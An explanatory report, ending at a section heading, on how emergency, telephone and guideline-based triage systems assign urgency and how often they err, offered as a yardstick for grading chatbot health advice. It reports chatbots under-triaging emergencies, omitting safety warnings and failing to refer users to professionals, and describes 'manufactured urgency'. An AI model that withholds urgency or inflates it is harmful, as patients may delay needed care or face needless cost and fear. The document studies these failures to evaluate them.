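# Clinical triage standards as a reference for judging urgency in AI health advice

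## What triage is, and how advice on urgency can be wrong

Triage means sorting people by how soon they need medical care and where they should get it. Staff do it at the door of an emergency department, call handlers do it over the telephone, and people do it at home when they wonder whether a symptom can wait. Many people now put that question to a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Researchers usually judge the chatbot's answers by comparing them with what clinicians would have advised.

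*Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes how Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70-hour weeks, uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether to take time off for a doctor's appointment or simply monitor an ailment. Suppose she types in a stomach pain that began yesterday. If the reply is "rest and see how it goes", she goes to work. "Book an appointment this week" means giving up a morning, and "go to the emergency department" means giving up a good deal more. Clinicians call the action advised a disposition. A reply that only lists possible causes also affects what she does, because without advice to act she will probably carry on as before. Even replying with a question amounts to advising her to wait for now.

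Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) build a test on this point in *CARE-BENCH*. They use a language model to code every free-text reply as one of four actions: ask for more information, self-care or monitoring, non-urgent care, or urgent care. In one of their examples, a user writes only that they feel dizzy and asks what to do. ChatGPT's reply starts with sitting down and sipping water, then gives a long list of signs that should prompt a 911 call, and only at the end asks the questions needed to choose between these actions. Listing such signs is a form of safety-netting, which means telling a patient which later signs should make them seek care sooner. Each part of the reply is medically reasonable, but a dizzy person has to work out which part applies to them.

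A disposition does not require a diagnosis. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* gives the example of someone with severe chest pain and breathlessness, who should seek emergency care even if the cause is still unknown.

### How many people ask

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026. In the past year, 32% had used AI for health information or advice, and 16% had used it to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek medical care. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), which draws on a June survey of 3,488 adults, reports similar figures of 34% and 15%, although Pew worded its questions differently. In a further poll in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least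 monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

The companies' own numbers are larger and need more careful interpretation. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT healthcare questions, but that total includes questions about insurance and billing. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the share that involves triage. It analysed over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot and found that nearly one in five concerned the symptoms, test results or conditions of the user or someone close to them. About one in seven of these questions was on behalf of someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied 15,555 health conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.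 It classed 15 to 18% of them, depending on the country, as questions about symptoms and health concerns.

Many of these questions come when surgeries are shut. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in the US fall outside the hours of 8am to 5pm, but 63% of the week would fall outside those hours even if clinics opened every day. Costa-Gomes and colleagues provide more persuasive evidence from Copilot, where they found that questions about personal symptoms in particular rise in the evening and at night.

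People also act on the answers. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a survey of 2,093 British adults. Among those who had used AI for health advice, 39% said one reason was that they were unsure whether a concern was serious enough to contact a GP, and 21% had at some time decided not to seek professional advice because of something a chatbot said. Some of those decisions were surely right, since many ailments do not need a doctor. The survey cannot show which decisions were sensible and which were dangerous, so someone has to judge the individual cases.

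### Three different tasks

In an emergency department, the patient has already arrived, and triage mainly decides who is seen first. Someone assesses the patient face to face, can take a pulse or blood pressure, and assigns an acuity level based on how urgently the condition needs attention. English departments use five levels, none of which corresponds to staying at home: immediate resuscitation, very urgent, urgent, standard and non-urgent.

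Telephone triage determines whether a caller should travel for care, and how soon. England's NHS 111 line takes more than 50,000 calls a day. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, describe how a call handler without medical training follows a computerised set of questions. About a quarter of callers go straight to emergency care, 15% get self-care advice, and roughly half go on to an urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically calls them back and triages them again. The researchers recorded the call handler's and the clinician's decisions on a seven-level scale, from "emergency" through care within one, two or six hours down to self-care. Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017), in *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, say telephone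 advice is more likely to understate urgency partly because there are no visual cues or clinical tests.

The two scales do not match, even for the same patients. Sexton and colleagues linked 98,946 calls to hospital records. Emergency departments rated 6,182 of the patients who then attended as standard or non-urgent, but the telephone clinicians had assigned about three quarters of them a level of six hours or sooner. Much of this difference may not be error, because a caller with abdominal pain can need an examination that afternoon and still rank low in a queue that includes a cardiac arrest. The researchers counted a call as "potential" under-triage only if the telephone clinician chose a level less urgent than six hours and the patient then received one of the top two levels in the emergency department or entered hospital as an inpatient within 24 hours. About 1.7% of calls met that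 definition.

Self-triage at home comes before either of these. Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2022), in *The Triage Capability of Laypersons*, point out that most episodes of care begin with a patient deciding, alone, whether and where to seek help. The choices are coarser here. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave participants three options: call an ambulance or go directly to the emergency room, see or call a doctor, or treat the symptoms themselves. People at home have no training and no test results from that day, but they know what is normal for them and can watch a symptom for some hours. A symptom checker is a program built to ask set questions and return a disposition, so it collects the same items from everyone. A general-purpose chatbot may have little information beyond what the user thought to type. With either tool, the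 user makes the final decision and may ignore the advice.

Chatbots perform this last task. A study that graded their advice against emergency department acuity levels would partly be comparing answers to two different questions.

### Over-triage and under-triage

Most studies of such advice use vignettes, short written patient cases that serve as test items. Researchers invent some vignettes and base others on real cases. The 27 that Kopka and colleagues used came from patients who wrote down their symptoms while deciding whether to seek care. For each vignette, researchers set a reference answer, the disposition they treat as correct. Clinicians sometimes disagree about the right disposition, so "correct" here means matching the study's reference answer. Advice more urgent than the reference answer is over-triage, and advice less urgent is under-triage.

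In this invented example, a chatbot receives 40 vignettes, ten at each of four urgency levels. Each row below covers the ten vignettes that share a reference answer, and the numbers count the chatbot's answers to them.

| Reference answer | Advice: self-care | Advice: routine appointment | Advice: doctor in 24–48 hours | Advice: emergency department now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | **6** | 3 | 1 | 0 |
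| Routine appointment | 1 | **6** | 3 | 0 |
| Doctor in 24–48 hours | 0 | 1 | **7** | 2 |
| Emergency department now | 0 | 0 | 1 | **9** |

The diagonal shows the 28 matches out of 40 cases, an accuracy of 70%. The nine cases to the right of the diagonal are over-triage, and the three to the left are under-triage. The chatbot is cautious overall, but it misses one in ten emergencies.

Reversing the order of the table's rows, and of the numbers within each row, gives the results for a second chatbot, so the self-care row becomes the emergency row with its numbers reversed. The second chatbot also gets 28 cases right, for a score of 70%. But it under-triages nine cases and over-triages three, and it misses four of the ten emergencies, sending one of those four patients to a routine appointment. Few people would regard the two chatbots as equally safe, but the accuracy figure does not reflect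 the difference.

*Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* compares 91 American adults with 15 symptom checkers on 45 invented vignettes. Overall accuracy was similar, at 60.9% for the people and 58% for the programs. But the programs were better on average at detecting emergencies, correctly identifying 80.6% of them.

The self-care row of the table has no cells to the left of the diagonal because no advice is less urgent than self-care, so nobody can under-triage a self-care case. Similarly, nobody can over-triage an emergency, because no advice is more urgent than emergency care. The mix of vignettes therefore limits which errors a study can find. A set of only emergencies would show no over-triage, and a program that sent every user to hospital would score 100% on it. The same program would score 25% on the 40 vignettes above.

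The over-triage rate also depends on the denominator. Nine over-triaged cases out of 40 is 22.5%, but only 30 of the 40 could have been over-triaged, and nine out of 30 is 30%. Two studies can therefore report different over-triage rates for identical behaviour. Neither rate measures how far the advice was from the correct level. The self-care patient whom the first chatbot sent to a doctor within 48 hours was over-triaged by two levels, but counts the same as a patient over-triaged by one.

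When a study finds too much urgency at the bottom of the scale and too little at the top, the scale determines the direction of those errors, and only their size is a finding about the program. In the best-known recent test, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, under-triaged more than half of the cases that physicians had judged to be emergencies, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Any error on those cases had to be under-triage, so the finding about ChatGPT Health is how often it erred.

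Over-triage and under-triage are mismatches between the level of care advised and the reference level. Manufactured urgency and missing urgency depend instead on the facts known when the advice is given. Manufactured urgency is pressure to act sooner than those facts warrant, and missing urgency is a failure to press for action that they do warrant. The two pairs overlap but are not the same. A chatbot that knows only that someone has chest pain may have good reason to send them to hospital, even if the reference answer is less urgent. Another may correctly recommend an appointment within two days but add unsupported warnings that every hour counts. Urgency can also be missing when the advice to go to hospital is correct but appears as one option among several near the end of a long reply. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that recurring failures in real ChatGPT conversations included absent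 safety warnings and a failure to refer the user to a professional.

### What each error costs

Under-triage harms patients by delaying their treatment, and the harm can be serious. Sexton and colleagues found 493 patients whom telephone clinicians had rated less urgent than the six-hour level but emergency departments then rated very urgent or worse. Almost half of them were admitted to hospital.

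Over-triage spreads its harm across more people. The patient loses time and perhaps money, and 19% of AI health users told KFF that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for turning to AI. The patient may also spend a night frightened about a minor problem. Hua and colleagues cite research that links crowded emergency departments to delays in care and worse outcomes, so needless visits can also harm other patients by slowing the treatment of real emergencies. Over-triage also erodes trust, although the evidence for this is indirect. Hua and colleagues point out that clinicians override a large share of computer alerts after seeing too many of little value. Ordinary users seem likely to respond to chatbots in the same way, and so to ignore later warnings after being over-triaged.

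Telephone services weigh the two errors differently. *Identifying performance indicators to measure overall performance of telephone triage* describes the aim as minimizing under-triage while keeping over-triage acceptably low. What counts as acceptable depends on how many unnecessary visits people would accept to prevent one missed emergency, and they can reasonably disagree about that.

### Why use a clinical reference at all

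A reply can sound alarmist and be correct, so capital letters, deadlines and frightening words are not enough to judge whether its urgency is justified. In a case OpenAI describes, Ayrin Santoso's mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision, which the family put down to fatigue. ChatGPT warned of a possible hypertensive crisis and stroke, a blood pressure reading supported the warning, and the mother went to hospital. OpenAI chose this case to promote its product, so it doesn't show how often such warnings are right.

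A clinical reference lets us judge a claim of urgency against facts about the patient. If the dizzy user adds that one side of their body has gone weak, Hua and colleagues hold that they need immediate emergency care. If the user instead adds that they skipped lunch and recovered quickly, with no warning signs, brief self-care advice may be enough. Telling the user to "call an ambulance now" is warranted in the first case but is manufactured urgency in the second, a difference that can't be detected from the wording alone.

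## How triage protocols assign urgency, and how often they err

Most complaints fall between clear emergencies, such as sudden weakness down one side of the body, and clearly minor problems, such as hunger after a skipped lunch. For these, health services use protocols, which are fixed procedures that turn particular facts about a patient into an acuity level or a disposition. Emergency nurses once sorted patients largely by intuition. Mackway-Jones, Marsden and Windle (2006) object in *Emergency Triage* that nobody could reproduce or audit the results.

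Protocols differ in the facts they need and the kind of answer they give, as one patient's case illustrates. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), the study behind Mount Sinai's announcement, includes the case of a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours. Four uses of a rescue inhaler have brought only partial relief. The patient can speak in full sentences and is not straining the neck muscles to breathe. They have a breathing rate of 22 breaths a minute, a heart rate of 102, and an oxygen saturation of 93–94%. Their peak flow, a measure of how hard they can blow out, is 320 litres a minute, or 62% of their personal best.

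### The Emergency Severity Index

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four decisions that a triage nurse makes in order.

The nurse first decides whether the patient needs immediate life-saving treatment, such as help with breathing, an electric shock to the heart or adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction. If so, the patient is level 1. Tests do not count as treatment, so needing an urgent brain scan does not make a stable stroke patient level 1. A level 1 patient may still recover and go home the same day, as can happen with dangerously low blood sugar.

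If the patient needs no such intervention, the nurse decides whether the situation is high-risk. Level 2 is for patients who could easily deteriorate, whose symptoms suggest a condition that needs quick treatment, who are newly confused, or who are in severe pain or distress. Examples include chest pain that might be a heart attack, signs of a stroke, and fever in someone on chemotherapy. Pain of 7 out of 10 or more prompts the nurse to consider level 2 but doesn't require it. A patient with an injured limb can report 10 out of 10, receive ice and painkillers, and still wait, whereas severe pain from a kidney stone does qualify for level 2.

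This second decision takes a lot of judgement, and the Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which nurses got it right about 43% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the previous version of the index defined a high-risk patient as one "you would put in your last open bed" (Gilboy, Tanabe and colleagues, 2005, *Emergency Severity Index, Version 4*). The current version drops this definition because nurses in crowded departments had begun to rate patients by the beds available instead of by their condition.

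For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the department will use before it can discharge, admit or transfer the patient. Blood and urine tests together count as one resource, an X-ray as another, and intravenous fluids as a third. Tablets, splints and a physical examination do not count. Patients who need two or more resources are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5. The level can depend on the department, although according to the handbook a patient should need the same resources in any of them. In one of the handbook's own examples, a healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat is level 4 where the department routinely takes a throat culture, and level 5 where it does not.

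Finally, the nurse checks vital signs. An adult with a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% may belong in a more urgent level. In one of the handbook's cases, a 28-year-old has abdominal pain eight weeks after her last period. She would be level 3, but a heart rate of 120 and low blood pressure move her to level 2, because she may be bleeding internally from an ectopic pregnancy.

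The asthma patient does not need a life-saving intervention. It is debatable whether they are high-risk, which would put them at level 2. For mild to moderate breathing trouble, the nurse should check breathing rate and oxygen level before deciding. A nurse who decides against level 2 then counts the resources the patient will need. Medicine inhaled as a mist through a nebuliser is one resource, and a chest X-ray would be a second, which gives level 3. But the patient's heart rate and breathing rate are both just over the limit, so the nurse has to consider level 2 again. The handbook leaves that choice to the nurse's judgement, and either level seems defensible.

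### The Manchester Triage System

The Manchester Triage System, common in Europe, starts with the patient's complaint. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* (Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues, 2017) describes 52 flowcharts with titles such as "Headache", "Wounds" and "Shortness of breath". The nurse picks the chart that fits best and reads down a list of signs and symptoms, called discriminators, with the most dangerous at the top. The first one that applies determines the patient's colour. Each colour has a maximum wait to see a clinician: zero minutes for red, 10 minutes for orange, one hour for yellow, two for green and four for blue.

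Some discriminators are general and appear on many charts, while others are specific to particular complaints. *Autonomic dysreflexia in a tetraplegic patient due to a blocked urethral catheter*, a case report, lists general discriminators for three categories. A blocked airway, inadequate breathing or shock puts a patient in the red category, severe pain or altered consciousness in orange, and moderate pain in yellow.

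For the asthma patient, the nurse might choose "Shortness of breath in adults". None of the general discriminators for red or orange fits someone who is alert and talking, so the result depends on discriminators specific to breathing, such as oxygen level and peak flow. A saturation of 93–94% is low but not very low, so the most likely colour is yellow, with a wait of up to an hour. ESI would not give a waiting time, because it only ranks patients.

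Mackway-Jones and colleagues say that local services set the time limits, and that politics influences them as much as medicine does, particularly for the less urgent colours. The one-hour limit for yellow patients therefore partly reflects what a health service has promised, and is weak evidence of how long those patients could safely wait.

### Telephone and online protocols

A telephone protocol has to rely on questions that a caller can answer. Many American nurse advice lines use the Schmitt-Thompson protocols, a library arranged by symptom and named after the physicians Barton Schmitt and David Thompson. Call handlers at England's NHS 111 get their questions from software called NHS Pathways. The Manchester system also has a telephone version, whose manual by Marsden and Newton (2016) includes a dictionary of questions as well as discriminators.

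Schmitt-Thompson and NHS Pathways both start with the most urgent possibilities and work down. The opening questions cover problems that could kill the caller within minutes, such as a blocked airway or heavy bleeding, and a "yes" leads to an ambulance. After a "no", the questions move to problems that need care within hours, then within days, until an answer settles the disposition or only self-care remains. The disposition is based on the most urgent possibility that the caller's answers haven't ruled out, not on a diagnosis.

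That order makes over-triage part of the design. A person with a strained chest muscle can give the same answers as a person having a heart attack, so a protocol that must not miss the heart attack will send both to hospital. A nurse can use clinical knowledge to separate some of these callers, but a 111 call handler has far less room to do so. Clinicians later call back about half of NHS 111's callers and can correct some of the over-triage.

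NHS 111 also has an online version, in which users answer the same fixed questions on a screen, much as they would with a symptom checker. No one is there to hear their breathing or notice that they have misunderstood a question.

Hospital systems also lean towards caution, though less heavily. The publisher of the current Manchester manual, by Mackway-Jones and colleagues, calls the system "risk averse". In ESI, vital signs can move a patient up from level 3 but never down from level 2. If a confused patient arrives and nobody knows their history, the nurse must assume the more dangerous possibility, that the confusion is new, and assign level 2.

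### Disease guidelines

A disease guideline describes how to recognise and treat a particular condition, including when it becomes an emergency. Researchers rely heavily on these guidelines when they test chatbots. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* cites at least one guideline in support of each of its 39 scenarios, which range from sore throat to aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery.

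Guidelines can be more exact than triage protocols because they apply to fewer patients. The Australian Asthma Handbook's *Severity classification of exacerbations and acute asthma* classifies an attack as severe if the patient shows any one of several signs, including being unable to finish a sentence in one breath, using the neck muscles to breathe, and having an oxygen saturation of 94% or less. The asthma patient's oxygen reading alone is enough to classify the attack as severe. At home without an oximeter, the same person would notice only that they can walk and talk, and would probably conclude that the attack was mild to moderate.

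Other measurements require a hospital. The British Thoracic Society's *Asthma Emergency Assessment Pathway* covers adults who have arrived there with an asthma attack. Staff check breathing rate, heart rate, oxygen and peak flow in everyone, but take a blood gas sample only if oxygen is below 92% or there are signs of severe or life-threatening asthma. The ChatGPT Health study includes a raised carbon dioxide level in its explanation of why its asthma patient is an emergency. That measurement comes from a blood gas test, so few people will have it when deciding whether to leave home.

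The more basic difficulty is knowing which guideline applies. That is easy for a person with long-standing asthma. But another scenario in the same study describes leg cramps in a patient with chronic kidney disease, and the relevant guideline is the one for high potassium, which can stop the heart. A user who types "leg cramps" has no reason to consult that guideline, and only a blood test can confirm that it applies, so a chatbot has to suspect high potassium before it can use the guideline.

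A correct diagnosis does not determine urgency. The Manchester group tried to find "sentinel diagnoses" that could be used afterwards to check whether a nurse had triaged correctly. They gave up because the final diagnosis did not reliably predict how urgent the patient had been on arrival. Mackway-Jones and colleagues give the example of patients with a sprained ankle, who can arrive with severe pain, moderate pain or none.

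### What a chatbot user can supply

Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, built a simulation of emergency triage that separates the information a nurse has at the start from what only the patient can report. The nurse's information includes the first measurements and the patient's earlier records. The patient's includes how the symptoms developed, other symptoms, allergies and medicines. A chatbot usually starts with neither, and gets the patient's information only if the user volunteers it or the chatbot asks.

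| Protocol | Main inputs | A user at home can usually give | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Severity Index | Appearance, mental state, pain, risk factors, expected tests, vital signs | Symptoms, pain score, medical history, medicines | A trained look at the patient, the forecast of tests, oxygen saturation |
| Manchester | Main complaint, discriminators, some measurements | Complaint, pain, how it began, often temperature | Signs of shock, a judgement of whether breathing is adequate |
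| Telephone or online | Answers to fixed questions | Nearly all of it | A check on whether the answers are right |
| Disease guideline | A diagnosis and the measurements specific to it | A long-standing diagnosis, some home readings | A new diagnosis, blood tests, heart tracings |

The gaps vary from user to user. Many people with asthma own a peak flow meter, people with diabetes can often measure their blood sugar, and anyone with a clock can count a pulse. A chatbot that asks for these readings could get some of the information a triage nurse would have. Looking at the patient is harder to replace, and the Emergency Nurses Association treats it as the quickest way to judge stability. Skin colour and effort of breathing alone can show that someone needs immediate treatment, before anything is measured. The person who is ill may be the worst placed to notice either, especially if they are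 confused.

Telephone protocols are thus the closest match to a chatbot conversation. They need only what a caller can report, and they return a disposition.

### Why a hospital level is not advice to someone at home

The handbook's examples show that the five hospital levels cannot be matched one by one to steps of home advice, such as an ambulance for level 1, a doctor's visit this week for level 3 and self-care for level 5.

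Two of its level 3 patients are a 22-year-old who has had pain in the lower right abdomen since early morning, and a 45-year-old whose leg has swelled after a 12-hour car journey. The obvious worries are appendicitis and a blood clot, and neither patient should wait until next week for an appointment. The ChatGPT Health study includes similar cases, and its reference answer for both is either a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or the emergency department now. The asthma patient may be only level 3 or yellow on arrival, yet the study's reference answer is to go to the emergency department immediately.

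Level 5 is no easier to translate into advice, because it measures how little the hospital will have to do. A three-year-old with earache is level 5, and so is an adult with no symptoms who needs a new prescription for a lost inhaler. A growing mole would probably be level 5 too, if it needed only an examination. But the mole may be melanoma, and the ChatGPT Health study's answer is to see a doctor within weeks. A level 5 rating doesn't mean that any of these three patients can do without a doctor.

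Urgent cases can also look trivial from home. A health worker who has just pricked a finger on a used needle feels well but is assigned level 2, because preventive treatment against infection works only if it starts soon.

Mackway-Jones and colleagues state that the Manchester system does not determine whether a patient belongs in emergency care. A researcher who wants to grade a chatbot using hospital triage levels therefore needs a second rule that assigns a disposition to each level, and must justify that rule separately.

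### How often ESI levels prove wrong

The largest test of ESI covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments run by Kaiser Permanente, between 2016 and 2020. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, compared the level that the nurse assigned with the care that the patient went on to receive. A panel of emergency doctors and nurses wrote the rules, and a computer applied them to the records. In simplified form, they were:

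| Level assigned | Under-triage if the patient later had | Over-triage if the patient later had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible | Fewer than two resources and no critical intervention |
| 2 | A life-saving intervention within an hour of arrival | Fewer than two resources |
| 3 | A critical intervention at any time in the department | Fewer than two resources |
| 4 | Two or more resources, a listed intervention, or admission | No resources |
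| 5 | Any resource, a listed intervention, or admission | Not possible |

By these rules, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits. Over-triage accounted for 28.9% and under-triage for 3.3%.

Much of this error is less alarming than "a third wrong" sounds. A level 3 patient who needed one type of test instead of two counts as over-triaged, even though nobody misjudged the danger. The researchers also defined "meaningful" errors more narrowly. Meaningful over-triage, in which a level 2 or 3 patient used no resources at all, occurred in about 7% of visits. Meaningful under-triage, which mostly involved level 3 and 4 patients who went on to need a critical intervention, occurred in about 1.1%.

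The figures are worse for the sickest patients. Nurses had placed only 65.9% of those who needed a critical intervention in the top two levels. Some of the patients placed lower had strokes that needed clot-dissolving drugs, or septic shock that required a ventilator.

Nurses missed a third of these patients even though they gave high priority to many who turned out not to need it. The published rates imply that about 3% of visits involved a critical intervention, while nurses assigned 18% of visits to level 1 or 2. Only about one in nine of those high-priority patients had such an intervention. The study did not count most of the rest as over-triaged, because a level 2 patient who had blood tests and an X-ray counts as correctly triaged. The index is therefore more cautious than the 28.9% over-triage rate suggests. Much of that caution is surely right, since a patient with chest pain deserves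 quick attention even if the tests come back normal.

Judging triage by later care also gives the researchers information that the nurse didn't have. The drug that most often led to a level 3 case being counted as under-triaged was concentrated glucose, which treats low blood sugar. More than half of the patients who received it were taking insulin or similar diabetes medicines. Some may have arrived with low blood sugar that the nurse missed, while others may have developed it during a long wait without food. Sax and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot fully separate these cases. But when they checked the rules against 200 records, clinicians who had not seen the computer's classifications agreed with them 96% of the time.

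After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients were 18.5% more likely to be under-triaged than white patients. Under-triage rates also differed threefold between hospitals, even though all of them used the same version of the index. That version has since been replaced, so the study cannot show whether the current one does better.

In a later study, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) examined 5,929 patients from the same hospitals who had a major heart attack, an aortic dissection or bleeding around the brain. By the same rules, 36.7% were under-triaged. These included at least 939 patients at level 2, whom the nurse had recognised as high-risk but not placed at level 1. About one in five of all the patients were at level 3 or below.

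When nurses under-triaged patients with an aortic dissection, doctors ordered a chest scan about 9 minutes later and a drug to protect the artery about 18 minutes later than for correctly triaged patients. The under-triaged patients also spent about an hour longer in the department before moving on to definitive care. Under-triaged heart attack patients had no meaningful delay, because these hospitals give a heart tracing within minutes to anyone who might be having a heart attack, whatever their triage level. Good hospital safeguards can make a triage error harmless, but they don't protect a person whom a chatbot has told to stay at home.

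In the same study, fewer than half of the patients with bleeding around the brain had headache recorded as a main complaint, and fewer than half of those with a dissection had chest pain recorded. This is one reason these conditions are hard to spot, since a protocol that starts from the main complaint puts many of these patients on the wrong pathway.

### The Manchester system and the problem of comparison

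Zachariasse and colleagues tested the Manchester system on 288,663 patients at two hospitals in the Netherlands and one in Portugal. They afterwards sorted patients into three groups by urgency. The most urgent had very abnormal vital signs, needed intensive care or emergency surgery, or died in the department. The middle group were admitted to an ordinary ward or received a nebuliser or intravenous treatment. Everyone else was low urgency. Over-triage among adults ranged from 26.9% to 44.0% across the hospitals, and under-triage from 6.2% to 14.1%. Over-triage was more common in children, affecting up to half of them.

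The system placed 87% of the most urgent adults in red or orange at the Portuguese hospital but only 47% at one of the Dutch ones. Missing data may explain some of that gap. The Portuguese hospital had no data on emergency surgery or admission to high-care beds, so fewer of its patients could qualify as most urgent.

These figures don't show that ESI under-triages less than Manchester, because the two studies define errors differently. Suppose the asthma patient receives a nebuliser, improves and goes home without further tests. Under the Manchester study's rules, a yellow rating would have been correct. Under the Kaiser rules, levels 2 and 3 would both have been over-triage, because the patient used only one resource.

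A much smaller study shows how much measured error rates can depend on the outcome used to define urgency. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* followed 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness and counted only those admitted to a critical care unit as urgent. Almost any sensible handling of chest pain would look excessive by that standard. ESI's over-triage rate was 65.5% and its under-triage rate was 1.3%.

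Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of triage systems in emergency care*, reviewed 66 studies of 33 systems. They found no accepted measure of a patient's true urgency, so they used admission to intensive care as a stand-in. In the ESI and Manchester studies, nurses had assigned the top two urgency levels to between 58% and 88% of adults admitted to intensive care, depending on the study. Neither system was clearly better, although one of the reviewers, Kevin Mackway-Jones, also edits the Manchester manual. Two thirds of the studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect.

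A newer comparison, discussed in *Comment on van wegen et al* (Mirhaghi, 2025), reported in-hospital mortality of 6.3% in Manchester's least urgent category and 0.8% in ESI's. However, a death later in a hospital stay does not show that the patient needed a doctor within minutes of arrival. Hospitals using the same system also differ greatly, so attributing this large gap to the protocols would require more evidence.

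Telephone triage is harder to check because many callers never reach a hospital where someone could test the advice. Sexton and colleagues found a 1.7% rate of potential under-triage among NHS 111 callers. This rate is not directly comparable with Kaiser's 3.3%, because its denominator includes people who stayed at home and got better. It also leaves out callers who needed an ambulance but whom a clinician told to seek care within six hours.

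Over-triage on the telephone can also send someone to hospital unnecessarily, whereas in the Kaiser hospitals it put patients too far forward in a queue they had already joined. A chatbot's over-triage is like the telephone kind, so we can't use the 28.9% from Kaiser to judge how much of it to tolerate.

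## How often clinicians agree on urgency

The asthma patient could be ESI level 2 or level 3, so two careful nurses might give different answers without either making a mistake. If clinicians often differ like this, a chatbot that contradicts one of them may agree with another. Published agreement scores range from about 0.2 to above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that range reflects real differences between groups of clinicians, but much of it comes from which statistic was used.

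### Kappa

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of clinicians who give the same case the same level. Unless all the clinicians agree, it is lower than the share who chose the most common level. Suppose five of six clinicians choose "emergency department now" and the sixth chooses "doctor in 24–48 hours". Only 10 of the 15 possible pairs match, so pairwise agreement is 67%, even though most people would call five out of six a consensus.

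Some matches are luck. Two people who picked among four levels at random would agree a quarter of the time. Kappa corrects for this by expressing agreement, in the words of MedCalc's *Inter-Rater Agreement (Kappa)*, "as a proportion of the agreement that remains after chance agreement is removed":

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this invented example, two doctors, Khan and Lewis, each rate the same 100 vignettes. The rows show Khan's answers and the columns show Lewis's.

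| | Lewis: self-care | Lewis: routine appointment | Lewis: doctor in 24–48 hours | Lewis: emergency department now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan: self-care | **20** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Khan: routine appointment | 5 | **15** | 5 | 0 |
| Khan: doctor in 24–48 hours | 0 | 5 | **15** | 5 |
| Khan: emergency department now | 0 | 0 | 5 | **20** |

The two doctors agree on 70 of the 100 cases. Each doctor uses each of the four levels 25 times, so if their answers were unrelated, both would choose self-care in 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, of cases. The same is true of the other three levels, so chance agreement is 25%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 0.60.

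Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the doctors. Suppose Khan and Lewis now rate 100 ordinary callers, and each puts 80 at one level and 10 at each of two others. Chance agreement rises to 66%, and if they still agree on 70 cases, kappa falls to 0.12. Kappa can therefore be low because most of the patients belong at the same level.

### Partial credit for near misses

Kappa in this form counts all disagreements equally, whether the doctors are one level apart or three. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for smaller disagreements. On a four-level scale, linear weights give a one-level disagreement two thirds of the credit for a match, and a two-level disagreement one third. Quadratic weights raise these to eight ninths and five ninths. The formula is the same, except that average credit replaces agreement.

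Khan and Lewis never differ by more than one level. With linear weights, their average credit is 0.90, compared with 0.58 for unrelated answers, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.76. With quadratic weights, the average credit is 0.97, compared with 0.72 for unrelated answers, and weighted kappa is 0.88. The same answers give a kappa of 0.60 without weights, so kappa depends on the weighting chosen.

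Partial credit is often reasonable, since it rarely matters much whether a mild rash gets self-care or a routine appointment. But quadratic weights give just as much credit for a disagreement of the same size at the most urgent end of the scale. For 30 of the 100 patients, at least one of the two doctors would choose the emergency department. For ten of those 30, the other doctor would let the patient wait a day or two, and the weights give each of those disagreements nearly full credit.

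A high weighted kappa can hide frequent errors on high-risk patients. *Evaluating implementation of the emergency severity index in a Belgian hospital* (2014) tested newly trained nurses on written ESI cases and compared their levels with the handbook's answers. The nurses chose the handbook's level in 77.5% of cases. Kappa was 0.72 without weights, 0.84 with linear weights and 0.92 with quadratic weights. But the nurses misplaced 37.8% of the level 2 cases, which are the high-risk patients, almost always at a less urgent level.

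In *Adjusting weighted kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability*, van der Wulp and van Stel (2009) argue for weighting each error by how serious it is. The Belgian researchers also tried a triage-specific weighting, which gave a weighted kappa of 0.79.

Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, also objects to weighted kappa. Most emergency patients fall in the middle of the scale, which leaves little room for the wide disagreements that the weights penalise. That is true, but the objection seems only half right because the clustering also raises the agreement expected by chance, which lowers kappa.

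### Nurses using triage scales

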